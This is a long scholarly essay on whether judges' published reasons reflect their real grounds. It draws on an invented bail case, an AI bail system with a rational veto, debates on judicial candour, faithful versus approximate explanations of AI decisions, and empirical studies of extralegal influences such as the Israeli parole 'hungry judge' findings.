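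Suppose the file also contains the hospital letter, which excuses one absence, and a single missed date is not enough in law for a refusal. The letter defeats the argument from the missed dates, and if the module finds no other ground, it vetoes the refusal. The intuitive module then proposes release. In the other version of the loop, the system might change the refusal to release with daily reporting and check whether the law supports that. Either way, the man is released because of a legal argument that had no effect on his score.

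The veto will work like this only if the engineers make the rational module look for objections. If it stops at the first complete argument for refusal, it may never reach the letter. The engineers also have to fix the rules and the evidence before the decision comes in, and limit the number of attempts at a justification. A module that can keep trying looser readings of the law until one fits will eventually approve almost anything, and a language model in the same role might be able to produce an argument for any result.

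We can measure the veto's effect by having the rational module try to justify the opposite decision as well. Suppose it does this for 1,000 bail files and can justify only refusal in 100, only release in 200, and either decision in the other 700. The veto can change the outcome for at most 300 people. In the other 700 cases, the score determines the decision and the rational module only writes the justification.

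Those 700 files could include two men with identical records and different postcodes. One scores 0.62 and goes to jail, and the other scores 0.44 and goes home. The system can justify each decision separately but has no lawful reason for the difference, and a module that examines one file at a time can't detect this. MacCormick's requirement would expose the problem if the engineers built it in. The module would have to record the ground for each decision as a general rule, such as "two unexcused absences mean refusal", and veto any later decision that broke the rule without a lawful distinction. But consistency doesn't settle which decision should change, and if the earlier one always stands, the second man goes to jail because of the first man's postcode.

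## The reply that having to publish reasons restrains judges

Wasserstrom's reply to the realists concerns whether good reasons support a finished ruling. Another reply is that having to publish reasons restrains judges before a ruling is final. A judge may start from a hunch, but she can act on it only if she can defend it publicly, as Frank partly conceded. Posner (2013), who had been a federal appeals judge for thirty years, held that opinion writing "cannot be divorced from decision making".

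Defenders of the view that having to publish reasons restrains judges point to the work of writing, the commitment that giving a reason creates, the prospect of appeal, and the influence of colleagues and training. Each restrains judges only under certain conditions.

### "It won't write"

American judges say "it won't write" about a result that seemed right until they tried to justify it on paper. Patricia Wald, who had sat on the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., since 1979, says in *The Rhetoric of Results and the Results of Rhetoric* (1995) that the true test of a decision comes when the judge reasons it out in writing, and that judges sometimes change the reasoning or even the result partway through. Oldfather (2008), in *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function*, collects similar reports. Judge Alvin Rubin described deciding who should win after reading the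 briefs and studying the record, then finding that he could not reach that result "in acceptable professional form". Posner wrote that reasoning that seemed sound in the head can look half-baked once written down, because a writer starts to wonder how other people will react to it. He added that judges who leave the drafting to others lose this benefit.

Oldfather explains the effect using research on writing by two psychologists, Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia. Inexperienced writers mostly put down what they already know. More practised writers keep checking whether the text says what they mean and whether they believe it. They may realise that readers won't understand a key term, try to define it, and discover that they had no clear idea of it themselves. In the invented bail case, the judge might write that the man is "unlikely to return" and then have to give her reasons. If the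 file shows that he missed two hearings but attended nine others, she may find the claim harder to justify than she expected.

The evidence that this happens in court is mostly judges' accounts of their own thinking, which was also the weakness of Frank's evidence for hunches. None of these judges counted how often they were unable to write an opinion justifying the result they had reached. Liu (2016), in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, did find experimentally that judges followed the law more closely if they wrote their reasons first. Oldfather thinks that writing usually changes the rationale and only occasionally the winner. A new rationale doesn't help the party who still loses, but it matters a great deal to other people. If a driver wins because he was not careless, later drivers learn something different than if he wins because the person he hit was careless too.

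Writing out reasons can make a decision better or worse. In three experiments, Winston Sieck and Frank Yates found that people who wrote out their thinking were less influenced by the way a choice was worded. But when Sieck and other colleagues asked people to judge how analogous two stories were, those who had to justify their answers in writing did worse. They relied on surface similarities, which are easy to put into words, and neglected deeper ones. This is a problem for lawyers, who spend much of their time comparing cases.

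Oldfather concludes that writing helps with step-by-step legal reasoning and makes no difference when the answer is obvious. Writing may do harm when a decision depends on many things that are hard to put into words, such as whether a piece of evidence would prejudice a jury more than inform it. He suggests that judges making those decisions list what they considered without saying how much each item counted. He admits that the research is limited, and the experiments did not involve judges deciding cases.

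For written reasons to restrain a judge, the judge also needs time to write and some reason to care about the result. In the year to September 1994, by Wald's figures, the federal appeals courts issued 7,019 published opinions and 20,114 unpublished ones, which nobody could cite as precedent. Courts produced most of the unpublished ones within hours or days. Wald had seen judges agree on an unpublished ruling to avoid arguing in public about which law applied. *Written Opinions in State Intermediate Appellate Courts* found nine states that let their intermediate appellate courts decide appeals without writing anything.

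English judges have traditionally given their reasons aloud, with little time for drafting. Ehrenberg (2004), in *Embracing the Writing-Centered Legal Process*, explains that the English expect to hold judges accountable by watching them decide in open court. If that practice restrains judges, an audience must provide some of the restraint that Americans attribute to writing.

### A reason covers more than one case

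MacCormick held that a court must apply its reading of the law to every similar case. Frederick Schauer, an American legal philosopher, argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that giving a reason already creates such a commitment, though not an absolute one, because a reason is more general than the decision it supports.

Suppose the judge wants to release another defendant who has missed two hearings, because he has a small child at home and she feels sorry for him. If she orders his release without giving a reason, she commits herself to nothing. If she writes that she is releasing him because he has a small child, her reason covers every defendant with a small child. Of the next 100 defendants who have missed two hearings, 40 might have small children, and she might want to keep 30 of those in jail. She would have to release all 40 or explain why a child mattered in the first case and not in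 the others. She could choose a narrower reason, such as that he is the child's only carer, but she must then be willing to release everyone it covers, perhaps five of the 40. If she can't find a lawful reason that she would be willing to apply again, she has to keep him in jail.

By Oldfather's account, Schauer thought that giving reasons suits decisions where we want abstraction better than decisions where the details of the individual case should count. Committing to a stated reason can also spread a mistake to later cases. Sherwin describes Schauer's later concern that judges resolving a concrete dispute are prone to several cognitive biases while making a rule for other people's cases. For example, pity for one father may be a poor guide to how courts should treat all parents who miss hearings.

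The commitment restrains a judge only if inconsistency has consequences for her. In private life it often has few. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* points out that people may decide an earlier choice was a mistake, or stand by two choices they can't reconcile. Courts have less freedom. According to Stevens's *Setting Precedents Without Making Norms?* (2020), a court must either follow a precedent that applies to a new case or find a sufficiently good reason to distinguish it.

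Courts can discourage inconsistency by treating more of what they write as binding. Lawyers usually distinguish a *holding*, which binds later courts, from *dictum*, a remark that does not. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, defined a holding broadly, as any ruling that expressly resolves an issue in the case. *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent* (2023) found that the court then became more likely to follow its precedents when the parties disputed what counted as a holding. The change also gave judges an incentive to overreach, because more of what they wrote would bind their successors. Precedent may matter less in the highest courts. Schauer himself concluded that it had only a "rare" and "weak" influence on the US Supreme Court, though Edmundson, in *Schauer on Precedent in the U.S. Supreme Court*, thinks he exaggerated.

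A series of drug-testing cases that Wald describes shows how a commitment can disappear. In 1989, the Supreme Court allowed the government to test some employees without suspecting them individually. It listed several relevant factors, including whether people worked in an ordinary office, where colleagues might notice a drug problem. Wald's court then decided four cases:

- It upheld random tests for Justice Department staff with top-secret clearances, but not for prosecutors or for staff with access to grand juries.
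- It upheld tests for mail-van drivers with secret or top-secret clearances, and called it significant that they did not work in a traditional office.
- It upheld tests for White House staff with secret clearances who did work in a traditional office.
- It upheld tests for customs employees who had no such clearance but could use sensitive databases.

The court gave reasons every time, but those reasons did little to restrain the next panel of judges. The Supreme Court had not said which factors were essential, so later judges could treat a factor as important when it favoured testing and unimportant when it did not. A judge who lists factors without ranking them commits herself to much less than one who states a rule.

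### Appeal and criticism

A judge who expects the losing side to appeal should avoid giving reasons that would not survive the appeal. This restraint works only if someone can spot a faulty reason and has a real chance of changing the result.

Errors of fact are much harder to catch than errors of law, which any lawyer can check fairly easily by looking up a statute or a precedent. Wald says case records were not practically available to the public and often sat in archives far from the big cities. Higher courts also saw their job as correcting legal errors, so a judge who slanted the account of the record could make a decision "review proof" unless a colleague objected.

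Sometimes even a colleague's objection fails to restrain judges. The US Information Agency dismissed a gay Foreign Service officer named Krc, and a grievance board ordered it to take him back. Wald's court held that the agency had dismissed him for his sexual orientation, not misconduct, so the board, which could hear only misconduct cases, had no jurisdiction. When the case returned, a different panel found on the same record that the agency had dismissed him because of indiscreet conduct and undisclosed information about him, so his orientation did not matter, and he lost again. Wald pointed out the contradiction in a dissent, but the ruling stood, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

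Most litigants have little chance of reaching the Supreme Court. When Wald wrote, the federal appeals courts were the last resort for almost 49,000 appeals a year, while the Supreme Court decided fewer than 100 cases. Fear of reversal is therefore a more plausible restraint on trial judges than on appeals judges. Even trial judges have some protection, because appeals courts overturn their findings of fact only for clear error.

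### Colleagues and craft

The other judges on an appeal court panel are the first to criticize a draft opinion, and they can withhold their votes. In Wald's court, at least one other judge had to join an opinion before it could become precedent, and she says that most judges will give up their preferred reasoning to get full agreement. The restraint weakens when the panel already agrees. Wald recalls that in the mid-1980s Judge Robert Bork wrote a sweeping opinion on the right to privacy when he upheld the Navy's action against an officer for homosexual conduct on base. A minority of the full court protested strongly, though she thinks nobody would have contested a narrower ruling based on the facts.

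Bargaining between judges also affects what a reader can learn from a published opinion. A judge may accept a result she dislikes if the opinion avoids a line of reasoning she dislikes more. The judge writing the opinion may leave out an issue on which the panel disagrees, or dismiss it with a stock phrase about points that need no discussion. The published reasons are then those that enough judges would sign, and may not be the reasons that led any of them to the result.

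Llewellyn, Frank's fellow realist, gave a broader account of restraint in *The Common Law Tradition* (1960). He listed fourteen "steadying factors" that help to make appeal courts' decisions predictable. They include group decision, the published opinion, and argument by lawyers on both sides. Others, such as legal training and a shared understanding of what a competent lawyer may do with a precedent, operate long before a case arrives. For example, it probably never occurs to an experienced judge to refuse bail because of a man's surname, so she does not have to reject the idea for lack of authority. This kind of restraint depends on judges having absorbed the training and wanting to do the job well.

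### How far doctrine bends

Llewellyn's book also supplies material for the realists' rejoinder, since it catalogues 64 techniques that courts have used to follow, stretch or avoid a precedent. *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* describes the realists as thinking that judges could find support for a preferred outcome somewhere in the vast number of earlier cases. If a skilled writer can always find such support, having to publish reasons does not rule out any result.

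Wald gives this rejoinder a good deal of support. She says there is now a precedent for virtually every proposition. A judge who wants to extend an old case describes its principle in broad terms, and one who wants to avoid it dwells on differences in the facts. In two opinions written about a year apart, the same judge described the same test for reviewing decisions of the National Labor Relations Board. In one, the judge promised "a very high degree of deference", and in the other, the judge warned that the court would not "merely rubber stamp" the agency's decisions. Wald implies that the agency won the first of these cases and lost the second. Over time, she says, courts build up a "winning" and a "losing" version of a standard, and a judge can quote the one she needs instead of analysing the case. The reasons published in earlier cases, which were supposed to limit her, then give her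 a choice.

The best answer to the rejoinder is that judges have more room in some cases than in others. Oldfather imagines a convicted man whose only argument on appeal is that the jury should not have believed the main prosecution witness. Deciding whom to believe is the jury's job, so he loses, and even a sympathetic judge who writes well could do little for him. The wording of the law matters too. A judge has little room under a rule that two unexcused absences mean refusal of bail, but a great deal under a rule that she may refuse bail whenever the circumstances as a whole suggest a risk of flight.

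Wald thought that precedent indisputably controlled very few of the cases on her court's regular docket. Her estimate excludes the appeals that the court disposed of summarily and the disputes that nobody thought worth appealing, so we cannot infer from it how often the law is clear in general. It does suggest that doctrine leaves judges the most room in the cases that produce long, carefully reasoned opinions, which are also the ones law students read.

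Wald ultimately rejected the realist picture of judges reasoning backwards from a fixed result, at least for appeal courts, because colleagues, precedents and the judge's own integrity restrain them. But she also wrote that judges decide outcomes and then tell the story so that the outcome looks necessary. The two statements are compatible if the restraints rule out some results and leave the judge to choose among the rest. A judge who dislikes the bail defendant's neighbourhood would struggle to write an opinion that keeps him in jail if he had attended every hearing and nothing else counted against him. With two missed hearings in his file, she can write one easily, and it could match word for word the opinion of a judge who had never noticed his address.

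## The demand that judges and algorithms give their actual reasons

If a man has missed two court dates and this is a lawful ground for refusing him bail, Wasserstrom would call the refusal justified even if the judge dislikes the man's neighbourhood. Many people would still say that the judge has wronged the man.

David Shapiro, an American law professor, asked in *In Defense of Judicial Candor* (1987) who would be "Grinch-like enough to argue for lack of candor". Fallon answers in *A Theory of Judicial Candor* (2017) that almost no one would, though perhaps more people than one might expect. Fallon thinks defining candour is harder.

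### How much a judge must disclose

In *Judicial Sincerity*, Schwartzman (2008) starts with sincerity, which he treats as the narrower duty because a sincere speaker can still deceive people. He repeats a story about St Athanasius, who was rowing on a river when his persecutors came the other way and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. Athanasius truthfully answered, "Not far away," and rowed past them.

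Candour adds a duty to disclose. Shapiro used the word to mean honesty, so a judge must not write or support a statement she believes is false, and must say enough to avoid knowingly misleading her readers. Scott Idleman, who criticised the ideal in *A Prudential Theory of Judicial Candor* (1995), defined it more broadly, as disclosing everything the judge believes is relevant to the decision.

Schwartzman illustrates the difference with an appeal judge who sees two grounds for a ruling, each sufficient. The judge prefers the one that would extend the law in a direction he likes, but his two colleagues think that ground is legally wrong. He writes an opinion for all three based on the other ground and does not mention his preference. Shapiro would see no lack of candour in this, but under Idleman's definition the judge is not fully candid, because he has left out something he thinks is relevant.

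Schwartzman thinks the judge has done his duty. Under Schwartzman's rule, judges must publish at least one reason they believe is sufficient to justify the ruling, and must not put forward any reason they believe is insufficient. They don't have to give their best reason or all of their reasons, and he regards full disclosure as more than their duty requires. Shapiro doubted that full disclosure was possible, since any explanation can be followed by a deeper one. Frank asked for more than any of them, because he wanted judges to publish the personal experiences that had swayed them.

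Applied to the bail case, the three standards give different results:

| What the judge does | Gives a reason she believes sufficient (Schwartzman) | Avoids knowingly misleading readers (Shapiro) | Discloses all she thinks relevant (Idleman's definition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks the missed dates and the serious charge are each enough, and cites only the dates | Yes | Yes | No |
| Knows the address swayed her, thinks the dates are enough, and cites only the dates | Yes | No, if readers will assume that the dates decided it | No |
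| Thinks the dates are not enough, and cites them anyway | No | No | No |
| Was swayed by the address without noticing, and cites the dates | Yes | Yes | Yes, as far as she knows |

Schwartzman's rule has a gap, because as worded it allows the judge who knows that the address swayed her to stay silent about it. He wants the public to be able to debate the actual grounds of a judgment, but a reason that a judge believes is sufficient may not be one that influenced her decision. He would probably object to her silence, because he also wants to stop judges misleading people about their grounds.

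A duty of sincerity cannot make judges disclose influences they haven't noticed. The realists wanted judges to examine their motives more closely, but Altman (1990) argued against this in *Beyond Candor*. A judge who wrongly believes that the law settles nearly every case may restrain herself to live up to that belief, and introspection could destroy the belief. She can still honestly report the reasons she thinks she had. If Altman is right, some judges decide better because they misunderstand how they decide, and their sincere opinions will be a poor guide to what influenced their decisions.

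### What the losing side is owed

Schwartzman's argument for sincerity begins with courts' power to use force. He holds that officials may use force on people only for reasons that those people could in principle understand and accept, whether or not they actually agree. A judge therefore needs a sufficient reason for her ruling. She owes that reason above all to the person who loses, especially if he never chose to be in court. She also owes it to future litigants, because the ruling may bind them as precedent.

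A judge also has to publish the reason for her decision, because she may be wrong to think it sufficient, and other people can find the mistake only if they can see her reasoning. Litigants seem to want reasons too. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, while she was an appeals judge in Washington, reported that her court promised an immediate decision to parties who would give up the written opinion, and that nobody had accepted the offer in nearly five years.

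Nothing so far requires the judge to believe the reasons she publishes. Golding called it unfortunate if she does not, but he thought that whether a decision is justifiable depends on how well it is reasoned, not on the judge's sincerity. Schwartzman accepts that sincerity does not determine whether an argument is sound, but he answers that judges are more likely to give a sufficient reason when they believe it is sufficient. That is plausible on average, although a clever judge who is determined to reach a result may argue for it better than a less able but honest colleague.

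His other answer, that insincere reasons prevent people from debating the real grounds, is more persuasive. Suppose the man produces hospital letters that excuse both absences. If the missed dates were the judge's real ground, she should now release him. If the real ground was his address, she can look for another lawful reason to keep him in jail, and he has used his one chance on an argument that could never have changed her mind. His complaint is that he was never told what he had to rebut. To know that, he needed the operative reason, but Schwartzman's rule requires only a reason that the judge believes is sufficient.

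### The case for holding back

Shapiro also defended candour for its consequences. He thought it limits judges' power and builds trust, and that a general rule of honesty could be worth keeping even when its benefits are hard to see in a particular case. Krotoszynski (2022), in *On the Importance of Being Earnest*, similarly argues that constitutional doctrines that rest on sincere reasons effectively constrain judges' discretion.

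Idleman also weighed consequences, and he opposed a strict duty of candour. He thought a court's public standing depends partly on unanimous or nearly unanimous opinions, which judges can sometimes produce only by hiding their disagreements. He also pointed out that a judge who insults her colleagues in print is being candid, and that the insult may be relevant because it helps lawyers understand the court. Schwartzman calls this a straw man, since no defender of candour thinks judges must publish every relevant thought.

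Other writers worry about the effects of a court openly choosing between deeply held values. In a talk about his essay, Schwartzman cites *Bakke*, the Supreme Court's 1978 decision on race in university admissions. Guido Calabresi, a law professor who later became a judge, saw the case as a choice between equal opportunity and correcting past racial injustice. He described the Court's solution as a legal subterfuge that avoided the choice.

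The standard example in favour of unanimity is *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the school segregation case, in which the justices worked hard to reach a unanimous decision. Schwartzman replies that the Deep South massively resisted the ruling anyway. He adds that a bitterly divided Court decided the 2000 presidential election in *Bush v. Gore*, and that a 2007 study found no loss of public confidence in the Court. Neither case shows what would have happened otherwise, and a dissent in *Brown* might have made the resistance worse. But Schwartzman's main argument doesn't depend on this history, because he thinks judges owe sincere reasons to the people they coerce even when sincerity loses the court some support.

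His rule is harder to apply when judges agree on a result but not on any reason for it. Suppose three appeal judges uphold the refusal of bail. One relies on the missed dates, another on the seriousness of the charge and the third on a threat to a witness, and each thinks the other two grounds fail. All three vote to keep the man in jail, though each ground would lose 2–1 if the panel voted on it separately. Two of the judges would be insincere if they joined an opinion based on any one ground. If they write separately, all three can be sincere, but the man is given three grounds that a majority of the court rejects, and later courts get no rule.

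Idleman concluded from such disagreements that full candour may be impossible. Schwartzman answers that judges can always write separately, and may also compromise on a reason they all believe is sufficient, even if it is nobody's favourite. The judges on the invented panel have no such reason. Readers of a joint opinion usually can't tell whether the judges shared such a reason. *Why write judgments* quotes Dyson Heydon, an Australian judge, on colleagues who add only "I agree" to someone else's judgment. He had no doubt that they sincerely agree on something, but asked "on what?"

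In the subtitle of *Sincerity and Reason-Giving* (2010), Cohen asks when legal decision makers may lie. Shapiro and Schwartzman both accept that lying may be justified when the law is gravely unjust, as it was for American judges who opposed slavery. Such a judge can apply the law, openly reject it, resign, or misstate what it requires. Schwartzman doesn't say exactly when misstating the law is justified, but he thinks such cases should rarely arise in a constitutional democracy.

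### Sincerity without beliefs

In 2023, Boris Babic and I. Glenn Cohen criticized common methods of explaining opaque models as "insincere-by-design". Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) report this criticism in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* and describe the methods it targets. One such method, LIME, explains a large model by using a smaller model that imitates it. The smaller model may be right about one case and wrong about the next.

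Several such imitations can fit the same outputs but give contradictory reasons, which researchers call the *Rashomon effect*. If rents in the bail defendant's city closely follow postcodes, one explanation might be his postcode and another his rent. Babic and Cohen think such explanations are of little use for correcting a model's mistakes, and call them "fool's gold".

A program can't literally be insincere. Schwartzman defines an insincere speaker as one who intends to say something she does not believe, and a program has no beliefs or intentions. But the people who present its output can be insincere. If court officials know that a tool produces only an approximation and print the result as "the reason for your refusal", they knowingly mislead the man and fail Shapiro's test. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would call these explanations "approximations", which is more honest. An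 approximation can still be wrong even when it is labelled as one, and a clerk who trusts the tool can sincerely pass on a false explanation.

Engineers can often test whether an explanation of a program's decision reflects how the program reached it, so there is less reason than with a judge to settle for the good faith of the person giving the explanation.

### Whether a plausible explanation is enough

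Metikoš and van Domselaar ask what explanation people are owed when a judge relies on AI. European law gives some of these people a right to an explanation, mainly so that they can contest the AI's output, but it does not settle whether the explanation must be faithful to how the AI produced that output or may be a plausible approximation. Metikoš and van Domselaar work out an answer from each of four theories of what makes a legal procedure fair.

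The paper uses the economic version of the utilitarian theory, which Posner set out in 1973. On this theory, a good procedure keeps the combined cost of wrong decisions and of running the courts as low as possible. Faithful explanations help people find errors, while an unfaithful one may lead them to challenge an input that hardly affected the decision. But a faithful explanation may require a simpler model, which is sometimes less accurate and can cost more to develop.

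Suppose an opaque model gets 30 of every 1,000 cases wrong, and its approximate explanations allow defendants to get 2 of those errors corrected, leaving 28. A simpler model gets 35 wrong, but its faithful explanations allow defendants to get 10 corrected, leaving 25. If defendants got only 5 of the simpler model's errors corrected, 30 would remain, and the opaque model would be better. A utilitarian would therefore require faithful explanations only where they lead to better outcomes overall, and might accept even the model that leaves more errors if it saved the courts enough money.

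Ronald Dworkin held that a person with the law on their side is entitled to win even if society is worse off as a result. A wrong ruling does that person a moral harm, which courts may not simply trade off against savings. He did not think anyone had a right to the most accurate procedure possible, and left it to democratic politics to decide how much to spend on avoiding mistakes. On this theory, an explanation should be faithful to the actual reasons for a decision, because a plausible guess at those reasons may not help the person find the error in their case. But since the purpose is a correct ruling, a Dworkinian would not insist on a simpler model if it substantially raised the risk of wrong rulings.

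On the dignitarian theory, a fair procedure treats people as rational agents who can take part in decisions about their lives, whether or not this changes the result. Metikoš and van Domselaar conclude that a plausible approximation of the model's reasoning is enough for this, provided nobody has made it up. The person affected can then discuss it and challenge the judge's reasons for relying on the model. The two cite Zerilli and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that demanding more from a model would be a double standard, because judges don't disclose how their mood or upbringing affected their judgments either.

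The double-standard argument has the same weakness as Brożek and colleagues' comparison with human minds, because a technician can often rerun the program. Respect for people as rational agents may also demand more than the paper allows. Schwartzman starts from the same idea and concludes that judges must believe the reasons they give. A judge can meet his standard by writing that she relied on the score of 0.62 because auditors had found the model reliable. The man can then dispute the audit, but he still doesn't know that his postcode produced the score.

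The relational theory starts from people's dependence on one another and holds that how officials treat people affects their self-respect and their sense of being equal members of society. It draws on research showing that people care about fair treatment separately from whether they win. A fair procedure should be neutral and trustworthy, show respect and let people have their say. Explanations must above all be understandable to the people who receive them. They need not be faithful to the actual reasons, because trustworthiness on this theory means that people feel the authorities care about them and want to be fair, which does not necessarily require honesty. The paper acknowledges the danger that a court could give a man a kind, clear and false explanation of a discriminatory score and leave him feeling respected.

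Metikoš and van Domselaar nevertheless prefer the relational theory because it takes account of people who lack the money, time or knowledge to challenge a model. They add that people must have an effective chance to correct mistakes, and conclude that explanations must be faithful and specific to the person's case. They would accept some loss of accuracy for this. The demand for faithfulness comes from their addition to the theory, which is close to Dworkin's concern with correct rulings.

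They also hope to regain the lost accuracy, because people who understand a model's output can point out its errors. In the invented figures, this happens if defendants get 10 errors corrected but not if they get only 5. The paper has no data on how many people would succeed in getting errors corrected. Its authors expect that many could not do it alone, so they also want courts to help people use the explanations.

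## How far irrelevant factors move rulings, and whether opinions disclose them

A sincere judge's published reasons are a fair guide to why somebody lost if the influences she doesn't notice seldom change the result, but they can be honest and still wrong if those influences often do. Frank relied on judges' recollections and the New York magistrates' figures. Later researchers have searched larger sets of court records for the effects of extralegal factors, and some have run experiments in which they introduce an irrelevant factor and then read what the judges write.

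### Parole and the judge's lunch

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), the best-known study of case records, tested the slogan about the judge's breakfast. It covered 1,112 rulings by eight judges on two Israeli parole boards. Nearly four in five cases were requests for parole, and most of the others asked for a change in the terms of parole or imprisonment. A judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and stopped twice to eat. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of the day and after each meal, and the share then fell to nearly zero before the next break.

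To test whether weaker cases came later in a session, Danziger and colleagues controlled for the seriousness of the crime, the time served, earlier prison terms and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation programme to go to. The pattern remained. They also argued that a judge could not time her breaks to suit the cases, because she learned the details of a case only when the prisoner came in. They attributed the pattern to the fatigue of making one decision after another, which leads judges to default to leaving the prisoner where he is. Refusals took less work, averaging 5.2 minutes and 47 written words, against 7.4 minutes and 90 words for favourable rulings. Nearly half of the refusals were postponements, usually for about a month, so not all the prisoners refused at the end of a session were refused permanently.

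The researchers surveyed lawyers and board members, who were not aware of any effect from a case's place in the queue. If the effect is real, the judges could not have disclosed it, however sincere they were.

### Lawyers, long hearings and a second set of files

The conclusion of Danziger and colleagues' study depends on the order of cases being unrelated to their strength. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, questioned this after examining 227 further decisions and interviewing a parole judge, three lawyers and several officials. They learned that a board tries to finish all the cases from one prison before it breaks, and that prisoners without lawyers usually go last. Those prisoners won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with lawyers. The success rate would therefore fall during a session even if judges never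 tired. But even if every prisoner with a lawyer went first, this difference would produce a fall of only 20 percentage points, far short of the 65 in the original study. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they took lawyers into account.

In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2016) thought the effect was too big to be true. Its standardized size was more than twice what psychologists conventionally call large, while a test of mental depletion in 23 laboratories had found almost no effect. He then simulated a judge who decides every case correctly and doesn't start a case that would run past the end of a one-hour session.

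Favourable rulings take longer, so they are less likely to fit into the last few minutes before lunch. With five minutes left, the simulated judge still has time for 46% of the cases she would refuse but only 12% of those she would grant. Suppose 36 of every 100 waiting prisoners deserve parole. About 4 of those 36 have cases short enough to hear before lunch, as do about 29 of the other 64, so only 13% of the cases she can still fit in will end in release. Her release rate therefore falls as lunch approaches, even though she decides every case correctly, and rises afterwards, when she hears the remaining deserving prisoners.

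The judge in Glöckner's simulation needs some idea of how long the next case will take, and the parole judges supposedly had none. Without that foresight, Glöckner could produce a fall in the success rate of only about 15 points, and that fall came from the original researchers' decision to leave out the last 5% of cases in each session. His simulation also can't easily explain why success rates were high first thing in the morning. He concluded that scheduling accounts for part of the pattern and that any effect of tiredness is probably small.

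Two of the original authors returned to the same parole setting with new colleagues and collected more files. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) analysed 804 rulings on new parole requests and found a weaker pattern, with success falling from about 60% to about 30%. After they adjusted for the prisoner's record, behaviour, lawyer and judge, each later place in the queue lowered the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points, so a prisoner heard tenth would have a chance about 12 points lower than one heard first. Later prisoners did have lawyers less often, as Weinshall-Margel and Shapard had said, but the decline remained after adjusting for this. Meier and colleagues also tested several predictions of Glöckner's account and found little sign that it was the main explanation.

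These data are better, though not from an independent team. It is still unclear how the boards ordered their cases. According to the original study, the order depended on when lawyers arrived. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's interviewees said cases were grouped by prison, with unrepresented prisoners last. Officials told Meier's team that the Prison Service had set the order at random. The fall from 65% to nothing probably has several causes, but a real effect of 10 or 20 points now seems plausible to us. Even an effect of that size would mean that some prisoners stayed in jail because of their place in the queue.

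### Colleagues, religion and politics

Other studies of court records report effects of a few percentage points. *The lifecycle of judicial bias* (Yoresh and Zou, 2026) found that when judges worked alongside biased colleagues, their acquittal rate for defendants of a different religion was 3.2 percentage points lower, and that this effect lasted for more than a year. Colleagues, whom Llewellyn and Wald counted on to restrain a judge, can also pass on a bias, and a judge who has picked it up from them is unlikely to notice it in a draft.

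The results can depend on which other factors researchers control for. Danziger and colleagues found no significant difference between Jewish and Arab prisoners. *Access to Justice via Parole*, which covers 2,361 Israeli cases, found lower odds of parole for the minority group, but only after controlling for other factors. A bias may not show in the raw figures if the prisoners it affects have stronger cases on average.

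Judges' politics have a larger effect, at least in disputed cases. In *Are Judges Political?* (2006), Cass Sunstein and colleagues compared votes on the US federal appeals courts in politically contested areas of law. Judges appointed by Democratic presidents voted for the liberal side about 52% of the time, and Republican appointees about 40%. The gap disappeared in some areas, including criminal appeals. In many others, judges' votes moved towards those of their colleagues on the panel. The 12-point gap means at least 12 votes in 100 would have gone the other way if a president of the other party had filled the seat.

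Ideology is less clearly an extralegal factor than lunch is. A judge may read statutes narrowly because she thinks courts should leave policy to legislatures. That belief predicts how she votes and may be why a president chose her, but she can state it openly and defend it as a view about law. If another judge claims the same method but reads statutes narrowly only when this helps the side she favours, her stated method is a rationalization. Comparing the voting rates of each party's appointees can't distinguish these two judges.

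*Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law*, which draws on half a million US asylum decisions, suggests that irrelevant factors have more influence when a judge has only weak preferences about the legally relevant facts. For example, the weather might sway a bail judge who finds the file evenly balanced or isn't paying much attention, but it will rarely sway one who cares whether the defendant missed his hearings.

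Some studies of court records also examine what judges wrote. *Are domestic war crimes trials biased?* reports that in Serbian war crimes trials, judges sentenced members of paramilitary groups more harshly than agents of the state, and described the paramilitaries' violence at greater length and more graphically. The paper's interpretation is that this lets a state play down its own wrongdoing. If so, it is an example of Wald's warning that a judge can slant the facts more safely than the law. But the paramilitaries' crimes may also have differed in ways that justified both the longer descriptions and the harsher sentences. Researchers who have only the records cannot change the defendant from a paramilitary to a soldier while keeping the crime the same.

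### One war crimes appeal with two defendants

In an experiment reported in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes each to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

The method is easiest to follow in *Precedent and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2019), which reused it. The judges decided the appeal of a senior officer who had helped supply an allied army that committed war crimes, and who knew about the crimes. The lawyers agreed on the facts and disputed one legal question, which was whether a person aids a crime only by directing help specifically at it or whether any substantial help is enough. Each judge worked on a computer with short briefs, the statute, the trial judgment and one earlier appeal decision, then chose to uphold or reverse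 the conviction and typed brief reasons.

Spamann and Klöhn randomly varied the precedent and the defendant in a case they gave to judges. The precedent was an earlier decision that leaned either towards the defendant or against him. The defendant was either an unsympathetic Serb or a sympathetic Croat, with a different biography and attitude but the same legal position. Law professors who saw a description of the study predicted that the precedent would matter more. The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the two men's convictions differed by 45 percentage points. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but did not mention the defendant's personal characteristics.

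This is the strongest evidence here for the realists' causal claim, because the experiment assigned each judge a defendant at random. Someone reading the opinions can miss the defendant's influence. Liu and colleagues report that the American judges generally referred to the precedent and often claimed to follow it. A lawyer seeking to reverse such a ruling would naturally attack the judge's reading of the precedent, but that reading seems to have had little effect on the rulings in this experiment.

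The study had only 32 judges. If judges were evenly split, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 35 points between two groups of 16. The precedent could therefore have had a moderate effect that the study missed, and the effect of the defendant may well be smaller than 45 points. Both precedents were also weak, so a careful judge could properly give either of them little weight. The favourable one contained a helpful definition in a dictum, and the lawyers could distinguish the unfavourable one because it concerned an officer in the same organisation as the killers.

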